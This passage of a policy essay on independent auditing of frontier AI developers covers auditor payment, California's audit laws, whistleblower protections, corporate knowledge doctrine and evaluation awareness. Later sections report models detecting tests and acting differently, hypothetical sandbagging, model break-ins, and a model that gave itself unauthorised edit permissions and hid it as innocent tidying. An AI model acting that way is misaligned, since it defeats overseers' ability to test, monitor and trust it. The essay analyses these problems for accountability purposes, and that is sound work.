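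Financial auditing has the longest record of companies choosing and paying their own auditors, and the evidence on whether this biases audits is mixed. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron went bankrupt the following year. Clive Lennox studied British companies in the 1990s and concluded that they obtained more favourable opinions by deciding whether to keep or replace their auditors. But in 2002 Mark DeFond and colleagues found that, among American companies in financial trouble, auditors who earned higher fees were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than losing a client.

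That reassuring result may not apply to AI. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can withstand losing one. SB 53 covered about five developers when it became law, so an auditor that specialised in such companies could lose about a fifth of its market by offending one of them.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide better evidence about a remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed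 several things at once, it can't show how much the central fund achieved by itself.

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The Gujarat experiment suggests that whoever runs the pool should also assign the auditors. If developers could still choose their auditors, lenient ones would get more work even if the pool paid them.

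A pool would also need to cover computing costs. METR takes no fees from developers, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI, the company under investigation, covered that cost, and METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not mean METR's findings were biased, but few non-profits could have paid for the access themselves.

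SB 813 is milder, allowing a verification organisation to accept payment from the developer at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the results. This prevents developers from openly paying for a favourable result, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of another contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

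The proposal for audit assurance levels would put an "auditor of auditors" over the whole system, modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. In 2023 the board found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the figure overstates how common the problem is across all audits. Two decades of inspection have still not made auditors reliable, but outsiders would know much less about their failures without the board. An equivalent for AI could take away an auditor's accreditation, whereas California's register relies largely on somebody reporting misconduct.

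Bauer-Kahan also worries about audits that companies commission for show, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an audit. Both effects are plausible. A legal minimum level of assurance would limit the damage, because the least a company could do would still be a serious audit.

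### Conflicting standards

Technology companies often object that each new state law adds another set of rules. OpenAI made a general version of this argument in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. For audits, the worry is that a developer could face separate auditors for California, Congress and the EU, each with its own tests and definition of serious risk. Even within California, two verification organisations could examine the same model and disagree, because each proposes its own benchmarks.

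Much of this would be duplication rather than conflict, because a developer can usually satisfy two standards by meeting the stricter one. Answering a third auditor's questions would still take time that engineers could spend fixing what the first one found. Requirements could also conflict. For example, the European Commission can order a developer not to log what its evaluators do, while another auditor might want complete logs of how the model was used.

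SB 813 directs the state to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept audits done for other purposes if they meet its own requirements. Mondaq mentions ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, as one whose audits might be reused. This would save companies money, but an auditor can certify that a company has orderly management procedures without finding out whether its models are dangerous. If regulators required each audit to state its assurance level, they could accept one another's audits when they were thorough enough and reject cheaper ones that covered the same topics in less depth.

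## Employees who report or resign

An auditor who asks a developer for a list of its models can miss one that the company left off, but the engineers who use that model know it exists. Employees also see test results before anyone decides what to publish, so they are often the first to notice when a company's evidence does not support its public claims. For example, a developer might announce that it tested whether the released version of a model would help with biological weapons, when an engineer knows that the team tested an earlier version. The engineer can tell an attorney general that the versions differ without handing over any documents, and the attorney general then knows to demand the test log and the release record. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 presumably had this in mind when they asked it to preserve staff complaints about safeguards.

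### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. The promise lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and quotes an employment lawyer who called the threat "egregious and unusual".

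*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms with nearly $2 million at stake. After Vox reported on the terms, Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision allowing it. Days later, Gizmodo reported on leaked documents in which Altman and other senior executives had signed off on terms that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but without the leak nobody outside OpenAI could have questioned his denial.

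On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released most of them from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. OpenAI responded quickly to the publicity, probably because the threat to cancel equity was in writing and the company needed to keep recruiting.

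In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also argued that whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were legal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that they also complained that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first.

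The letter asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns openly, and to set up an anonymous way to report them to the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting them had failed. Companies would find the last request the hardest to accept, because employees would decide when the other ways had failed.

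### What California protects

California's transparency law, SB 53, meets part of the letter's demands. The table follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Question | SB 53's answer |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What may they report? | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's transparency rules |
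| To whom? | The Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
| How sure must they be? | They need reasonable cause to believe it |

A developer may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. But the Act does not protect an employee who gives an interview or posts test results online.

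Large developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses, so directors will find it difficult to claim later that they were not told.

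SB 53's definition of a covered employee is narrow. It clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but perhaps not a researcher who trains them. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, including a violation of SB 53. But they lack the extra protection SB 53 gives covered employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

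SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, and those who report that a developer has broken its own safety framework. Sayidali and colleagues write that the Act protects safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic, but that limit applies only to reports about danger. An OpenAI safety tester who thought the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards could have told the Attorney General without predicting a catastrophe.

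Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower rules in the final round of cuts, according to the California Legislature's September 2025 briefing. Developers often hire outside specialists to attack their models, and those specialists may see the worst results first. The six METR evaluators working inside Anthropic are not its employees either, so the Act probably does not cover them.

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if the suit succeeds, the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This rule matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a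 product launch and raising concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said her dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. SB 53's rule on proof probably would not have helped her, because her concerns seem far from a catastrophic risk.

### The European channel and the bill in Congress

In November 2025, the European AI Office opened an online channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act anonymously. People can write in any official EU language and send documents in any format. The Office can ask them further questions through an encrypted inbox without learning who they are. This helps because anonymous tips often lack details that investigators need.

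Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. But the directive operates through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher in San Francisco could use the AI Office's reporting channel and still have trouble enforcing its protections against an American employer.

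The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

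In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain too. If neither passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

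The Hugging Face attack shows why the wording of whistleblower protections matters. If an OpenAI employee had realised in June that the test environment was unsafe and had warned a federal agency, Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether current federal law would have protected them, because it mostly protects private-sector workers only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or to believe that OpenAI had violated the Act. Grassley's bill would require only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific.

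Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud. An Anthropic engineer who thinks an annual report misdescribes a safety test could rely on the act. It would not help an engineer who objects to the company building a dangerous model but thinks the company described the model honestly.

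### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His resignation post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

Some of Coxon's claims can be checked. He alleged that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Investigators could test this by comparing a company's internal messages with its interviews. He later told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Those colleagues could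 confirm or deny this.

He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that entering a race to build self-improving AI was "a hubristic gamble". These main charges are judgements, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a specific safety commitment. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction.

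Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes Hubinger's reply that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same reply, he estimated the risk at above 10% over the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best. This supports Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe. It is weaker evidence that the company hides those beliefs, since Dario Amodei has given a similar estimate.

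Hubinger was speaking personally, and Anthropic does not appear to have formally replied to Coxon. Mint reported the resignation alongside a recent company statement that it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Coxon had little financial reason to exaggerate or keep quiet, because he left after four months and Anthropic employees' shares don't begin to vest until six. But four months in pretraining would have given him a limited view of how Anthropic tests its models and decides whether to release them.

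Coxon's resignation encouraged other insiders to speak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that people had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time key staff who remained at Anthropic endorsed the warning. Three days later Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, explained his departure in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), writing that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more at once. Benton warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that he wanted companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, report near-misses as well as incidents, and have outsiders confirm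 that they met minimum safety standards.

The resignation's effect on law is harder to trace. Newsom signed California's two auditor laws the day after Coxon resigned, but the Legislature had already passed them. A week after the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill later that month, around the time Amodei proposed bringing evaluators into AI companies. Coxon may have added urgency to all of these efforts, but the Hugging Face attack had too, and none had become federal law by early December.

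### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and published an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports that he had worked there for about three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He was therefore well placed to compare OpenAI's public safety claims with its private evidence.

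The most widely quoted parts of Robinson's essay are about culture. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs, and that its approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He also said that OpenAI relies heavily on releasing systems, finding their problems and then strengthening the safeguards. This claim is easier to check, because release dates and records of later fixes would show how often that happens. OpenAI has long defended the method, which it calls "iterative deployment". The disagreement is about whether it is safe enough for more capable models, where one failure could do much more damage.

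Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and to develop a better science of how models behave when unobserved before building much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. It also said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports its claim about holding back models. Outsiders would need training records to check how often it pauses training.

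Robinson's knowledge of how OpenAI's safety framework was drafted may help a regulator more than his views on culture. OpenAI has called the framework's wording ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Robinson helped draft it, so he may be able to testify about whether a high cybersecurity rating was meant to trigger the disputed safeguards by itself. His essay has had no visible legal consequence so far, but investigators can learn from it whom to interview.

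### Whether safety staff should stay

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had endorsed the "right to warn" letter, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers, he argues that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He invited them to join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, which had just won commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

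Bengio concedes the main argument for staying, which is that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Someone also has to run the tests that lead a company to shelve a model, as OpenAI did with Astra. If the most careful employees leave, their replacements may be less willing to write down a bad result. But staying does not guarantee influence. In June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and still advised that stopping it was not required. Coxon described a workplace where people accept that the race is happening and keep their heads down.

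An engineer who puts objections in writing and answers evaluators' questions frankly may do more for accountability by staying than by leaving, but one who stays and says nothing does not help outsiders. Employees who decide to leave have reason to report any violation first, because they will lose access to the records and SB 53 does not expressly mention former employees. Benton found a compromise by moving to METR, whose staff can see much of what Anthropic's employees see.

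### Secrets, grievances and shares

Employees who want to prove a claim often need documents they have promised to keep confidential. Federal trade-secret law protects a person who gives such documents in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who fears a danger that no law forbids can't rely on that protection. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information. The public can't tell whether they had exposed a safety problem, a product secret or something else, and colleagues who are also unsure may decide to say nothing.

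A company may also answer a critic by pointing to a grievance, such as a dismissal or a missed promotion. A grievance is a good reason to be cautious about the critic's opinion of the company's culture, but a claim about a particular test still deserves attention, because the logged result is the same whoever points it out. Regulators should therefore treat an insider's account mainly as a guide to what to request, especially when the insider saw only one team's work.

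Equity can discourage employees from speaking out even without a threat like the one in OpenAI's old agreements. Suppose an Anthropic employee holds 50,000 shares at the offering price of $83, worth about $4.2 million. If reporting a serious safety failure caused the shares to fall by 20%, the employee would lose about $830,000, even without retaliation by the company. Grassley's bill would not offset that loss because it offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, but only for information about violations of securities law.

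## What outsiders can establish about what a developer knew

A whistleblower can point an investigator to the test log that contradicts a developer's safety claim. The investigator may be able to establish from the log that the claim was false, but can seldom tell from it whether anyone at the company knew. For example, a developer might claim that it tested the released version of a model and found that it gave novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. If the model does give such help, the developer may have lied, been reckless, made an honest mistake, or missed something that nobody in the company could have discovered.

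### Four ways a claim can be false

If the head of safety had read a failing result and signed the claim to mislead people, the claim was a lie. If an engineer had warned that the results seemed to come from an earlier version, and the head of safety signed without checking, the claim was reckless. American courts in securities cases commonly define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care, in which the speaker knew of the danger of misleading people or the danger was so obvious that the speaker must have known.

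If somebody mislabelled a file and nobody noticed, a false safety claim was an honest mistake, though perhaps a careless one. The model might also have detected the test and performed below its ability in a way that no available method could have revealed. In that case, nobody at the company could have found out that the claim was false.

| Why the claim was false | Evidence that would help to show it | Suitable remedy |
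|---|---|---|
| Lie | Messages or testimony showing what the speaker believed before publication | Heavy fines, personal liability, repayment of gains |
| Recklessness | A clear warning that reached the speaker, and no follow-up | Fines and compulsory checks before future claims |
| Honest mistake | Records of a sincere check, and a prompt correction | Correction, compensation, a better procedure |
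| Incurable ignorance | Outside experts who had the same access and also missed the problem | More cautious claims, wider safety margins, research |

Lying about a risk and not knowing about it require different remedies. A fine may deter future lies, but it can't make a company discover something that nobody knows how to measure.

Laws differ on when a false statement creates liability. The SEC's fraud rule applies only to lies and recklessness, while liability for a registration statement also covers honest mistakes of fact. For opinions in a registration statement, sincerity matters after *Omnicare*. California's good-faith exemption protects a mistake only if it was reasonable.

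Recklessness and honest mistakes are the hardest to tell apart, because whoever made the claim may have believed it in both cases. An investigator has to find out whether the developer received a warning, who read it and how clear it was.

### How a company comes to know something

Courts usually treat a company as knowing what its people know. The US Supreme Court held in 1909 that prosecutors could attribute to a corporation the knowledge and purposes of agents acting within their authority. Under this rule, if a developer's head of safety lied in a model report as part of the job, the developer also lied. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article in a University of Chicago law review, points out that managers could get around the rule by dividing their staff into separate units so that no employee ever knew enough to be guilty.

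The leading case on divided knowledge is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch by handing a teller several smaller cheques at once. The law required the bank to report cash withdrawals of that size, but it reported none of these until it received a grand jury subpoena. The appeals court upheld the bank's conviction and approved an instruction that let the jury add together what different employees knew, so that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

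An AI developer's knowledge may be split among its employees in the same way. One employee writes in a report that the released version passed the test. Another knows that the testers used an earlier version, but never reads the report. Neither has lied, so under the ordinary rule the company hasn't lied. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the company knew both what it had claimed and the fact that made it false.

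Evidence of what a company's employees knew does not by itself show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, find that courts have generally refused to infer guilty intent by combining what different employees innocently knew. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected such collective knowledge as proof of scienter, the state of mind required under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Senior Justice Department officials also spoke against collective knowledge theories in 2025. Nyquist and her co-authors work for a law firm that defends companies, and they would welcome narrower liability, but the decisions they quote support their conclusion about intent.

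Nyquist and colleagues also argue that the Bank of New England decision depended on one person, the head teller Patricia Murphy. A former teller testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Their reading is less secure than they suggest, because the jury acquitted Murphy of helping the bank to break the law. The First Circuit also held that jurors could have found "flagrant indifference" in the staff's failure even to ask whether they should report the withdrawals.

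Evidence of flagrant indifference may be more useful against an AI developer than adding up what individual employees knew. The trial judge told jurors to consider whether the bank had informed employees of the law, checked that they complied and responded to new information. An investigator could ask similar questions of a developer, such as whether it told employees who write model reports to confirm which version the testers had used. The jury could also consider what the bank did after the charged period. Similarly, if a developer found an error in a model report and left the error online for six months, that would be evidence of its attitude when it published the report.

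Outsiders can sometimes infer that a developer knew a claim was false largely from the claim itself. In a 2008 securities case, a federal appeals court in Chicago imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Anyone senior enough to approve that announcement would have known it was false, so investors could establish the company's guilty state of mind without first naming the person. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that announced a month of biological-weapons tests but had run none. It would not help much if the developer had misreported a single score.

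### Whether a company can lie

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a group to believe something. Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes a claim when its members jointly commit themselves to it as a body, whatever they think privately. Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), objects that this makes it too easy for a group to avoid lying. Suppose a tobacco company's directors all knew that smoking was dangerous but jointly accepted, for financial reasons, that it was safe. On Gilbert's account, the company would believe that smoking was safe, and its reassurances to the public would be sincere.

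On Lackey's account, a group believes a claim if a significant share of its operative members believe it and their reasons, taken together, are not seriously incoherent. The operative members are, roughly, those whose views determine the group's position. A group lies if it states something it believes is false and intends to deceive. For a safety claim, the operative members probably include the executives who approve it and the people in charge of the tests, but not every engineer. If most of them believed, for compatible reasons, that the model was dangerous, passing a board resolution would not make the company's denial sincere.

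A company that deliberately divides its knowledge is a problem for this account. Suppose an executive keeps the people who see test results from seeing the model report, and keeps the people who approve the report from seeing the results. No operative member believes that the report is false, so under this account the company does not believe this either and cannot be lying, even though the arrangement may deceive the public as effectively as a lie.

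Lackey can reply that the company is bullshitting rather than lying, since she also discusses groups that make statements without caring whether they are true. That seems a fair description and is close to what the law calls recklessness. But on that description, careful planning is less serious than an ordinary lie, although the executive who designed the arrangement may be more to blame than one who lied in a panic after reading a bad result.

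In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis criticises legal scholars for overlooking this branch of philosophy. He also objects that the law applies one doctrine of knowledge to all corporations, although the practical and moral importance of knowledge varies with a company's size and industry. A start-up with five employees and a developer with thousands might both overlook a warning, but only the larger company could have assigned a team to look for warnings.

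### Documents, logs and people

Developers hold most of the evidence about what they knew. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see governance records, information about how a company allocates its computing power, and the internals of its models, though each kind of evidence can be misleading.

Emails and minutes are often the best evidence of what people knew, because they are dated and usually written before any dispute arises. They can show that a warning reached the person who signed a claim. But people who expect an investigation write more carefully or stop writing. In the US government's antitrust case against Google, the judge found in 2024 that the company had let employees' chats be deleted automatically and had trained staff to copy lawyers into emails, which could make the emails look privileged. An investigator can compare a sender's copy with the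 recipient's, check whether anyone opened an attachment, and look in calendars for meetings that have no minutes.

Outsiders can use test logs to establish which version a developer tested, when it did so and what score the model got. If the log includes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, and it matches the hash of the released model, the files are almost certainly identical. An evaluator can also repeat some of the tests to check for invented scores. Outsiders can learn little from the logs about who understood the result. A developer could also run a test forty times and keep the ten most reassuring runs, or train the model beforehand on similar questions.

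Records of computing use can expose runs that are missing from the log. If each run takes 50 hours of processor time and the developer reports ten runs, the records should show about 500 hours. If they show 2,000, the unexplained time would be enough for:

(2,000 − 500) / 50 = 30 more runs

Engineers may have spent that time fixing bugs, so the gap justifies questions but doesn't prove concealment. A company could also hide a job by relabeling it or running it on rented machines. Suppliers' bills would help catch this, but computing records cannot show what anyone thought of the results.

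Interviews can reveal doubts that nobody wrote down. However, a company can choose cooperative witnesses or rehearse them, and honest people misremember. Interviewers should therefore pick the employees themselves, question them separately and ask for details they can check against documents, such as who else attended a meeting. An auditor, unlike a court, cannot compel a reluctant employee to testify.

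Access to a model lets outsiders test what it can do now, but it doesn't show what the developer knew when it made a safety claim. But it can help them judge whether the developer could have known better. If a competent evaluator finds a dangerous ability in two days using ordinary methods, the developer could have found it too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. This shows that somebody could find these weaknesses, but not that anyone at Anthropic had already found them.

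Developers can limit this evidence by supplying a different version, allowing too little time or refusing access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic's refusal to give the UK AI Security Institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 caused concern inside the British government. A refusal gives outsiders less reason to accept a developer's account of the model, though it does not prove that the developer has something to hide.

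Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share with the auditor. This might also help auditors handle the volume of a large company's records. If the developer supplied the system, the auditor should first test it on documents containing planted warnings to check that the warnings appear in the summary.

Cross-checking works because a consistent deception takes more effort and usually more accomplices. One engineer can alter a test log, but would find it much harder to make the log agree with the billing records, other people's emails and three separate interviews. Even so, auditors could rule out a determined deception only at the highest assurance level, which is not yet feasible.

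### Claims built to be checked

Developers could make this work easier by writing claims that outsiders can test. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, argued that published principles were not enough and that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. It proposed ways to supply that evidence, including outside audits, rewards for people who find problems, audit trails that record how a system was built and run, and precise measurement of the computing power used in a project.

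A verifiable version of the biological-weapons claim might read: "On 3 March we ran version 4 of our test 12 times on the model file with this hash. Before testing, we gave an outside evaluator our rule that any score above 30% would count as meaningful help. The highest score was 22%." If this were false, someone with access to the logs could prove it without asking what anybody believed. If the highest score was actually 41%, the developer could not defend its claim by saying it had sincerely considered 41% reassuring, because it had already set the limit at 30%.

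Charnock and colleagues apply the idea to models that developers use internally. They want companies to disclose how long these models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Citing the 2020 paper, they argue that such disclosures give outsiders a record to check later claims and practices against. They would share the most sensitive details only with regulators and trusted third parties.

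A verifiable claim can still be a poor guide to safety. The 30% limit may be too high, or the test may measure the wrong skill, without the developer or anyone else knowing.

### When the developer does not know either

An outsider who read every email and log would learn at most what the developer knew, and developers are unsure how their own models will behave. One of the main reasons is evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and may then act as the testers seem to want.

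The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model appeared to accept the situation as real in only 4% of cases. It may not have been convinced that it was being evaluated in the rest, and the figure doesn't show whether it then behaved differently.

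As a worst case, imagine a model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves 2% of the time when it does not. In 1,000 tests, a model that suspected a test 96% of the time would be off its guard in about 40. The chance that it would behave well in all 40 is:

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%

The developer could then honestly report 1,000 tests without a failure, even though the model would misbehave in one of every 50 real tasks if it never suspected that they were tests. Searching the company's emails would not reveal the problem.

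Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

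The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was measuring. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI adds in *How we measure alignment* that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking the models, even though it did not accurately predict how often they would ignore a warning.

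Anthropic acknowledges similar uncertainty. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which the company says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In its share filing, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic also admits that it has in the past identified a significant acceleration in its own development only after it had happened.

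Developers are sometimes unaware of things they could have found out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because recent break-ins by its models had made the company less certain. Anthropic had overlooked the transcripts of one break-in for months. On the public evidence, its failure to account for that break-in earlier looks like an honest mistake that a better search could have prevented.

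Developers may find it harder to learn what their models are doing in future. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the UK institute's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Reading a model's internal activity

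Researchers can sometimes learn what a model's writing doesn't reveal by examining the computations behind it. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit something it should not have been able to change. It then hid what it had done and described this as innocent tidying, in comments that gave no hint of concealment. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns associated with concealment, and a tool that translates such patterns into words labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection", according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

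The same methods can detect when a model is aware of a test but does not say so, and Anthropic reports such awareness in Mythos 5. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used AI systems to examine the model's internal activity in transcripts from its automated audits. The analysis connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This figure is not comparable with the UK institute's 96%, which counted how often the model considered that it might be in a test, using a different set of tests.

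cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The complaint is fair, because a reader cannot correct a safety score without knowing whether awareness raised or lowered it. Researchers can investigate by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and running the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

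These methods cannot reliably detect deception. The translation tool can be wrong, and finding no signs of concealment does not prove there was none. Most outside evaluators also lack the deep access needed to repeat the analysis.

A model's internal activity can't reveal what executives believed. But once a researcher has written "cleanup to avoid detection" in a dated report, anyone who read it will find it hard to claim later that they thought the model was only tidying up.

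### Liability without a guilty mind

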